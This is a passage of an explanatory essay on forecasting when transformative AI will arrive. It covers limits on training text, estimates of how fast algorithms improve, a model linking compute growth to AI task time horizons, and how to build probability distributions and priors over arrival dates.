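A forecaster can treat the text limit as a hard cap, treat it as a loss of efficiency, or ignore it. Assuming a hard cap, where compute beyond the limit adds nothing, is too pessimistic even if no new data turns up, because a larger model still learns somewhat more from the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using larger models could add the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before progress levels off. With the scaling-law exponents used in the Direct Approach, 10 times the compute on fixed text improves a model about as much as 6 times the compute would if the data could grow too. For 100 times the compute, the equivalent is 18 times, and it never exceeds 50 times however much compute is added.

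The table applies these options to the earlier example, in which training runs start at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and must reach the equivalent of 10³² or 10³⁵ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Throughout, compute grows 3.75-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year.

| Largest run the text supports (FLOP) | Treatment of the limit | Years to 10³² | Years to 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Nothing | 4.4 | 7.2 |
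| 5 × 10²⁸ | Loss of efficiency | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | Hard cap | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | Loss of efficiency | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | Hard cap | 6.3 | 12.6 |

For the lower requirement, the data limit hardly matters unless it is a hard cap at a low level. For the higher one, a hard cap delays transformative AI by three to five years, and a loss of efficiency delays it by about half a year to two years. The loss of efficiency is the better default assumption because repetition, larger models and synthetic text all give diminishing returns rather than suddenly ceasing to help. A hard cap still deserves some probability as the bad case. Epoch AI staff polled in 2022 gave a 20% chance that a lack of data would markedly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, but the estimate of the data stock has risen since then.

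These delays do not simply add to those from money and chips, because slower growth in compute also gives developers more time to find other data. If spending levels off and compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the last tenfold increase in compute before the text limit takes seven years instead of less than two.

A forecast with no explicit limit on data can still assume that data will keep improving. Forethought thinks it plausible that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from better data. If so, anyone who extends that trend is also projecting further improvements in data. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* implicitly makes a similar assumption by treating progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, suspects that this is slightly too optimistic, especially if synthetic data proves hard to rely on. He moves his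 median for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for this reason and partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

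## Estimating how much more efficient algorithms can become

Better algorithms supply almost half of the growth in effective compute in the examples so far. Forecasters can't count future ideas the way they count chips and web pages, so most forecasts extend the past rate of improvement and guess where it will stop. Both the rate and the stopping point are more uncertain than the corresponding numbers for computing power.

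### Measuring the rate

To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger budgets, researchers track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown, for example, rebuilt 15 open-source image-recognition models and compared them with AlexNet, a leading model of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the chosen level of performance. If the level is easy, old models can reach it with a little more compute, so new algorithms seem to add little. Old models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard level, which makes new algorithms seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

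For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law like the one in the Direct Approach. They replaced the parameters, N, and the training tokens, D, with effective values that grow with the year, Y:

**N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))**

Y₀ is a base year, and a and b measure how fast better algorithms increase the value of each parameter and each token. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed error shrinks by a factor of e^(a+b) every year. They fitted this to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they found that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year (95% interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold),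 which forecasters usually round to threefold.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the model assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer also worked on the 2024 estimate, calls this assumption clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

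### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale to compare models that were never tested on the same ones. It estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, with an interval from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much faster progress. For each level on a widely used index of model capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year by the median of these lines, and about 60-fold by an average that weights the levels by the writer's judgement. The writer expects a fall of about 20-fold in the following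 year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Some of the difference from the 2024 estimate is real progress. MIRI's data include post-training, the refinements that developers make after a model has learned from its main body of text, and Bengio and colleagues report that a growing part of AI's improvement comes from this stage. But replies to the MIRI post objected that the figure is too high. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and some test questions end up in the training data. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so they need less training.

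MIRI's figure also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, while a developer trying to build the first transformative model has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI's example of such copying is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute.

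The table shows what each rate implies for the earlier example, in which a 2026 training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, compute grows 3.75-fold a year, and transformative AI would require 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

| Gain from algorithms per year | Gain over five years | Years until 10³² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 19 | 6.3 |
| 3-fold | 243 | 4.3 |
| 6-fold | 7,776 | 2.7 |
| 16-fold | 1 million | 1.3 |
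| 60-fold | 780 million | 0.3 |

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress determines both how far algorithms have come since 2023 and how fast they will improve from now on. At 60-fold a year, transformative AI would be about three months away. If that is absurd, either the requirement is wrong or a catch-up rate shouldn't be applied at the frontier, and the second is the more obvious mistake.

Epoch AI's review found estimates of yearly efficiency gains in the main training phase ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error bars. Its best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures that agree more closely, with halving times between six and eight months, but they refer to different things: one is the trend in training compute, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario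 Amodei, and one comes from the price of running open models. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right about training at the frontier.

### Gains that appear only at scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI doubts that design changes could explain such a large gain and suggests two other causes. Developers now train on much better data, and some improvements save more compute the larger the training run is.

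In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for that second effect. They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Most had reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold. Even after they added published estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 estimate implies about 22,000-fold for the same period.

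They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and fitted a curve to each type:

**excess error = A × C^(−α)**

C is training compute, and α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. Because the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, its advantage a little more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending both curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives this breakdown:

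- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers made training 352 times as efficient.
- A better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more in larger runs, contributed a factor of 3.7.
- Everything that works equally well at any scale contributed a factor of 2.6.

The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The final experiments took only three days on eight chips, so the curves have to be extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 models. If the gap between the two values of α were 25% smaller, the total would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be almost 36,000-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold. The share that depends on scale is more robust, and remained the majority in all of these variations.

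Epoch AI finds the evidence for the role of better data suggestive but not conclusive. AI capabilities have improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. Neither better data nor gains from scale seems large enough to account for the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress.

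### Why the growth rates do not simply multiply

The usual calculation multiplies the growth rates of hardware, investment and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues, for example, get about tenfold growth a year this way. This is a fair description of the past, but using it as a forecast assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year even if investment stopped growing. If most of the gains depend on scale, algorithms would improve more slowly in that case.

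Here the algorithm already exists, but its full benefit appears only in larger runs. This differs from the problem in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which developers need compute to search for better algorithms. The two effects can reinforce each other, because an improvement that matters only at scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so developers short of compute may never discover it.

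A forecaster can allow for this by splitting the measured rate into two parts:

**yearly gain from algorithms = a × [(1 − w) + w × c/c₀]**

Here a is the past rate of algorithmic progress, and w is the share of that progress that depends on scale. Compute grew at rate c₀ when the progress was measured and grows at rate c now. All three rates are in orders of magnitude a year. Suppose that algorithms improved threefold a year while compute grew 3.75-fold a year, and that compute growth then drops to 1.4-fold a year, as in Nesov's slow phase.

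| Share that depends on scale | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0-fold | 4.2-fold | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold | 6.7 |
| 88% | 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 9.7 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Researchers had to invent the Transformer, which was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. That gain is roughly half of the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale, and it did not depend on later growth in compute. A share of about 50% is therefore a more reasonable default, with the other two rows as the extremes.

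The choice of comparison can also make algorithms appear to be improving when they aren't. Mixture-of-experts models need about half as much compute as ordinary Transformers, whatever their size. Suppose developers train ever larger models of this kind and invent nothing new. The models would remain about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their efficiency relative to LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year. A forecaster who measures progress against a ten-year-old design could therefore keep reporting exponential improvement after developers had stopped finding better algorithms.

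### The brain as proof of what is possible

No theory predicts how efficient learning can become, but the human brain shows that it can be far more efficient than it is now. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP by the time a person reaches peak productivity, while Epoch AI's old central estimate is that transformative AI would require 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. If both figures were right, and if transformative AI had to do what a productive adult does, algorithms could become eight orders of magnitude more efficient than they were in 2023 before they matched the brain. If their efficiency tripled every year, that would take until about 2040.

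A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is 11 orders of magnitude above the brain's lifetime total. A forecaster who thinks that current algorithms would need an enormous amount of compute should therefore also think that they have a lot of room to improve. Cotra's long-horizon anchor fits badly with this, because its median is 14 orders of magnitude above the brain's total, yet she allowed algorithms to close only four of them. That can be defended as a judgement about what researchers will discover in time, but not as a limit on what is possible.

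The comparison depends on several assumptions. If the brain performs 100 times more operations than Cotra's central estimate, the gap shrinks by a factor of 100. The count also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure and a set of drives that took hundreds of millions of years to develop, and nobody knows how much of human learning depends on them. The genome is too small to contain most of what an adult knows, but it could contain a very good method of learning, which researchers would have to find for themselves. Once they found it, they would not have to repeat the search for each training run.

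The brain's hardware also differs from a computer's. A brain stores information where it processes it, and most of its cells are inactive at any moment. An algorithm that suits the brain might run badly on chips that have to fetch their data from separate memory. However, the comparison with the brain also understates what current training achieves, because no person learns law, chemistry and 50 languages, as a single AI model does.

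### How much room there is beyond the brain

Nothing suggests that the brain is the best possible learner. It has to learn from whatever a person happens to experience, while a developer can choose every example an AI system learns from. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) estimates that, after the first AI system that can do all of AI research without people, efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit.

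The estimate combines the gap between such a system and the brain's learning efficiency with the possible gain beyond the brain. For the latter, Davidson asked various people how efficiency could improve further and how large they guessed each improvement might be, then had others review the results. He calls these estimates especially speculative and has accepted the criticism that the range should be much wider. If efficiency tripled every year, 6 orders of magnitude of improvement would take 13 years and 16 would take 34.

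Earlier forecasters assumed algorithms had much less room to improve. Cotra allowed for at most a 100-fold gain in efficiency after 2020 for her short-horizon anchor. If efficiency has tripled every year since, it has already improved more than 700-fold. As with the sigmoids, the forecast ceiling was too close to the level when the forecast was made.

If the requirement is 10³² FLOP, it makes little difference whether the ceiling on algorithmic gains is five orders of magnitude, the median in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, or 16. The central projection for the largest run in 2030 is 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so algorithms would have to improve about 1,100-fold, or three orders of magnitude, between 2023 and 2030 to meet the requirement by then. Only a ceiling below that would cause a long delay. If algorithms stopped at a 100-fold gain, compute would have to grow another 11-fold after 2030, which takes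 about seven years at 1.4-fold a year. If the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, even the ceiling in the Direct Approach would cause a delay.

### What would count as evidence of a limit

To tell whether algorithmic progress is running out, a forecaster would need to see it fade at a fixed amount of compute. A fall in the measured rate of progress is not enough, because algorithmic progress should slow when growth in compute slows, even if researchers are still finding good ideas. Each year, an independent group could train a model by the best published method with 10²² FLOP and compare it with the previous year's model. At the chip speed used earlier, such a run takes about 7,000 chip-hours, which is affordable. The group should repeat the test with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, because an improvement that depends on scale would make performance rise more steeply with compute. The test would miss any methods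 the leading companies keep secret, and those companies publish less than they used to.

Progress per unit of research effort would be more direct evidence. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore roughly doubled with each doubling of cumulative research effort. If laboratories kept hiring at that pace but each doubling of effort improved efficiency less and less, that would suggest that ideas were running out, or at least getting much harder to find.

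The 95% interval around Tadepalli's estimate runs from a 1.4-fold to a 5.7-fold gain per doubling of effort. The return on research could fall by half and data of this quality would not show it.

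## Converting slower compute growth into a delay

Slower growth in compute means smaller training runs and fewer experiments that could lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues combine both effects in one model and arrive at a simple rule: the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. (These are logarithmic rates, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth.)

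### Deriving the rule

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

**Y = F(A × C)**

The second comes from the economics of research and gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

**A′ = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ**

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

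Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, k × E^λ / A^β. This rate falls when algorithms improve too fast for the supply of experiments, because A^β then grows faster than E^λ, and it rises when they improve too slowly. It therefore settles where A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that with compute growing at its current rate, efficiency growth moves halfway to this level in only months.

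They then use the historical record. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that can happen only if F is a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the result is

**growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute**

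The exponent of the power law, γ, is about 0.454, and λ/β is about 0.95 according to an earlier estimate for OpenAI. If compute grows tenfold, algorithms become 10^0.95, or about 8.9, times as efficient, so effective compute grows 89-fold and the time horizon grows by a factor of 89^0.454, or about 7.7. This roughly matches OpenAI's record, in which compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

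### A test on two families of models

Developers often release families of models in several sizes, which share algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups of results (R² = 0.906).

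The line levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the balance between parameters and data changed with size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that a well-balanced run would need to reach the same error. This raised R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling off may be real, and they don't regard the test as decisive.

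Allowing the returns to compute to diminish raised R² again, to 0.972. The fit improved only slightly, but under OpenAI's spending plan, the delay for week-long tasks goes from two years to seven. Thirty data points from two families are not enough to determine which version is right.

The test also covers only the first equation. Algorithms do not change within a family, so the results do not show whether experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. The model estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual threefold figure, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so almost any published estimate would fall within it.

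### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that computing would keep getting cheaper as before. Under these assumptions, AI systems complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

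The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the distance that remains when it begins:

**delay = (T − s) × (g₁/g₂ − 1)**

T is the wait if the old trend continues, s is the time until the slowdown, and g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of compute before and after it. If T is shorter than s, there is no delay.

In the earlier example, a time horizon of 16 hours that doubles every seven months reaches a working month after 3.4 doublings, or 24 months. If compute growth halves after a year, 1.7 doublings happen in that first year and the other 1.7 take 14 months each, so the total wait is 35 months. The table gives the same calculation for other targets and for a deeper slowdown.

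| Time horizon required | Months if the trend continues | Months if growth halves after a year | Months if growth falls to a third after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| One month (167 hours) | 24 | 35 | 47 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 49 | 86 | 122 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 72 | 132 | 192 |

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. An AI system's time horizon is always shorter at 80% success than at 50%. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, it is two doublings behind. Those doublings take 14 months on the old trend and 28 months after compute growth has halved.

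### Faster growth since 2024

The rule depends on a constant growth rate, which was already in doubt when Whitfill and colleagues published the rule in November 2025. Three months earlier, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. METR's larger task set suggests an even faster recent pace. However, METR warns that growth rates on its old and new task sets cannot be compared over the whole period, and that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

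Even if the rule is correct, the delay is shorter if the faster pace lasts, because AI systems make more progress before compute growth slows. With a doubling time of four months, they reach the working month in 14 months, and halving compute growth after a year adds less than two months. For a working year, the delay falls from 37 months to 16.

The rule still holds if growth in research compute sped up as much as growth in time horizons, because the two are then still proportional. Otherwise, each doubling of compute now brings more progress than before, or something other than compute is contributing. Whitfill and colleagues note that their delays are an upper bound if returns to compute increase, and a lower bound if returns diminish. The recent trend suggests the delays are an upper bound, but the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results suggests they are a lower bound.

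The cause could also be temporary, such as the one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning. The old ratio between compute growth and horizon growth would then return, and the seven-month calculation would again give the better estimate.

### Larger spending plans

OpenAI has raised its planned compute spending since the forecast. In February 2026, it told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute. By July it had raised its projection to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. The figure in a company presentation from the same month is $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

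When spending plans change, a forecaster can apply the same rule with new inputs. If OpenAI spent 43% more in every year than it planned in February, its time horizon at any date would be about 37% longer. That would bring a milestone forward by three months if the doubling time is seven months, and by six months if it is 14. Postponing the slowdown has a larger effect. In the worked example, the time horizon still reaches one working month on schedule if compute growth halves after two years instead of one.

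The reported totals do not show when growth would slow. They also include compute for serving customers, which does not contribute to research in this model. OpenAI also still has to secure the funding. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), the company expects to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, and is on course to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March.

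An estimate based on signed contracts is lower. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, calculates that OpenAI's disclosed agreements amount to $614 billion by 2030 if they all go ahead on time, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). OpenAI will presumably sign more contracts before then. But if spending stayed level after 2031, compute would grow only through cheaper hardware, at perhaps 1.4-fold a year. A time horizon that doubled every seven months when compute grew 3.3-fold a year would double about every 25 months at that slower rate.

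Developers can also partly offset a slowdown in compute growth by moving compute from experiments to training. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research compute and experiments take the rest. Raising training's share to half would make training runs five times as large. Algorithms would eventually be less efficient than otherwise, but the time horizon would still end up about 60% longer, a gain of 0.7 doublings. At 14 months per doubling, that shortens the delay by ten months. A company can do this only once, and once the shares are fixed, the time horizon again grows in proportion to compute.

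### Whether labour can replace compute

Researchers do not appear in either equation. The model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so it excludes by assumption the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour:

**growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of compute + α × growth of labour]**

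Here α is the weight of labour, estimated earlier at 0.67 for OpenAI. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including human researchers therefore changes the rule only slightly, and not at all if hiring slows along with compute.

AI labour could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. If it grew just fast enough to keep algorithms improving at their old rate after compute growth halved, time horizons would still grow about a quarter more slowly, because training runs would be smaller. In the worked example, a time horizon of one working month would then arrive after 28 months, a delay of four months instead of 12. Removing the delay altogether would require algorithms to improve faster than before. If α is 0.67 and compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold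 a year.

Labour may count for less than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those two losses are equally bad, α is only about 0.41, and labour would have to grow 17-fold a year to remove the delay. The answers are weak evidence because the questions were hypothetical and covered a short period, but they suggest that researchers consider compute harder to replace than colleagues.

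The most direct evidence against strict proportionality comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, where capability growth had roughly doubled. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, as The Indian Express reports. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this rules out the strongest version of the view that compute limits research, which holds that extra labour makes almost no difference. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become the bottleneck later. Slower compute growth could also deprive developers of improvements that work only in larger training runs, however much labour they have.

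The same result suggests that replacing compute takes a lot of labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because the rest of the progress comes from training compute, whose growth has not sped up. If experiments and labour matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four- to ninefold.

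However, the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

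METR's public statement also refers to training compute, whereas most of the compute in Whitfill and colleagues' model goes to experiments. Davidson writes that compute growth as a whole has not accelerated. If experimental compute did grow faster at Anthropic, the rule would predict part of the acceleration. Yearly figures for experimental compute, separate from compute for training and serving customers, would show how much of the acceleration remains to be attributed to AI labour.

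## Turning unknown limits into a probability distribution over dates

Every delay calculated so far assumes a date or a level at which growth slows, and nobody knows either. A forecaster can instead list several possible slowdown points, give each a probability, work out a distribution of arrival dates for each, and average the distributions using the probabilities as weights.

### Three slowdown points

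Suppose that the requirement lies between 0 and 12 orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, with every value in between equally likely. Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year up to the slowdown point and by 0.2 a year after that. The example is invented, although 12 orders of magnitude is roughly the distance from a 2026 training run to Cotra's evolution anchor. If r is the requirement and s the slowdown point, both in orders of magnitude above today, the earlier formula for a slowdown becomes

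**years to arrival = r if r ≤ s, or s + (r − s)/0.2 if r > s**

The median requirement is 6 orders of magnitude. If growth slows after 3, the first 3 take three years and the other 3 take 15, so the median wait is 18 years. If it slows after 5, the median wait is 10 years. If it slows after 8, the median wait is 6 years, because the slowdown comes too late to affect it.

To combine the cases, the forecaster averages the probabilities of arrival by a given date, not the dates themselves. After eight years, effective compute has grown by 4, 5.6 or 8 orders of magnitude, depending on the case. Each order of magnitude covers a twelfth of the possible requirements, so the chances of arrival by then are 33%, 47% and 67%. If the three cases are equally likely, the average is 49%. It then rises by 1.7 percentage points a year and passes 50% after 8.7 years. (The average of the three medians is 11.3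 years, which is not the median of anything.)

The table gives the number of years by which the chance of arrival reaches each percentage.

| Slowdown point | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 18 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 34 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 22 |
| All three, equally weighted | 1.2 | 3 | 8.7 | 24 | 35 |

The first two columns are identical in every row because effective compute passes the low requirements before growth slows in any of the cases. The 10% chance of arrival within 1.2 years therefore depends on the requirement and the current growth rate, but not on the limits. The last column varies by 20 years. Raising the probability of the earliest slowdown point to 60% and giving the others 20% each leaves the 10th percentile at 1.2 years, but moves the median to 12.4 years and the 90th percentile to 38.5.

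The late percentiles depend just as much on how fast growth continues after the slowdown. A rate of 0.2 is about what cheaper hardware would contribute alone, so the example assumes that better algorithms also stop contributing. If algorithmic progress continues at about half its earlier pace, the rate is closer to 0.45. The median then falls only from 8.7 years to 7.2, but the 90th percentile falls from 35 years to 18. A careful forecaster would use a distribution for this rate instead of a single value.

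A single slowdown point of 5.3, the average of the three, would have given the same median and a 90th percentile of 33 years. The two approaches differ more in the years when it is uncertain whether the slowdown has begun. After five years, for instance, the single value gives a 42% chance of arrival and the three cases together give 37%. Keeping the cases separate also lets the forecaster drop one when the evidence rules it out.

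### Why the yearly chance of arrival falls

Seen from today, the equally weighted example gives each future year the following chance of being the year of arrival.

| Years from now | Chance in each year |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8.3% |
| 4 and 5 | 6.1% |
| 6 to 8 | 3.9% |
| 9 to 28 | 1.7% |

The chance falls because slower growth covers less of the range of possible requirements each year. A year of fast growth covers an order of magnitude, while a year of slow growth covers a fifth of one. The chance also falls if we assume the milestone has not already arrived, from 10% in the third year to 3.3% in the ninth.

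This is the reasoning behind forecasts that transformative AI will come by about 2030 or much later. Evidence on money, chips and electricity suggests that growth in compute will slow around the end of the decade, so the years until then carry an unusually large share of the probability. In the example, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in less than nine years, then takes another 15 years to reach 75%.

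The slogan exaggerates by suggesting a gap between the early and late dates. In the example, the total chance of arrival in the fourth to eighth years is still 24%. "Much later" would also be too strong if growth after the slowdown were 0.45, because the yearly chance would then level off at 3.8% instead of 1.7%.

### Choosing a prior for a requirement of unknown size

The example treats every order of magnitude as equally likely to contain the requirement. Statisticians call this a log-uniform *prior*, a prior being the distribution that someone starts from before taking in further evidence. If L and H are the lowest and highest possible requirements in FLOP, then

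**probability that the requirement lies between a and b = log(b/a) / log(H/L)**

A distribution that is uniform in FLOP amounts to a confident claim that the requirement is high, though it might look more neutral than a log-uniform one. If H is 10¹² times today's level, the uniform distribution puts 90% of the probability in the highest order of magnitude, and the median requirement is 11.7 orders of magnitude above today's level. The log-uniform prior avoids this by giving every order of magnitude the same probability. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, notes that its density, 1/x, is the only one on the positive numbers that keeps its form when the units change.

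However, a prior that gives every order of magnitude the same probability can't cover the whole range from zero to infinity, because that range contains infinitely many orders of magnitude and the total probability would be infinite. The forecaster has to cut the distribution off at both ends, and choosing the cut-offs requires the opinions about scale that the prior was meant to avoid.

The lower end of the range is easier to choose than the upper end. AI has not reached the milestone, so forecasters can rule out requirements below today's level and scale the remaining probability up to 100%. Two forecasters who started with different lower ends but the same upper end will then agree. Someone who thinks present systems are clearly at least one order of magnitude short can start the range one order of magnitude above today's level, which moves the 10th percentile in the example from 1.2 years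 to 2.1.

The upper end matters far more. The next table keeps the three equally weighted slowdown points and changes only the top of the range.

| Highest requirement (orders of magnitude above today) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 18 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 35 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 24 | 61 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 39 | 87 |

Raising the top of the range from 12 to 18 delays the median by 15 years, which is more than the 12 years between the earliest and latest slowdown points. The choice of top has to come from an argument about AI, because the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either number. The evolution anchor is one such argument, and it gives a reason to stop at about 12.

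A sharp upper end also implies that the compute at the top of the range is certain to be enough. The forecaster can instead reserve some probability that no amount within the range is enough. Reserving 20% moves the median in the original example from 8.7 years to 16 and leaves no 90th percentile, because the chance of arrival never rises above 80%.

### Semi-informative priors

Some methods don't require estimating either what transformative AI requires or where scaling stops. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they know only how long researchers have tried to build it without success.

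The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for the chance of an event whose probability is constant but unknown. To apply it to AGI, forecasters count each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a trial that could have produced AGI. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, which gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

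But the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. With months instead of years as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a number that reflects how hard such projects usually are:

**chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)**

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial view; a low v means that failures reduce the chance quickly. If v is 1, as in most of Davidson's calculations, the chances for separate years combine into a simple expression:

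**chance of success within k more trials = k / (N + n + k − 1)**

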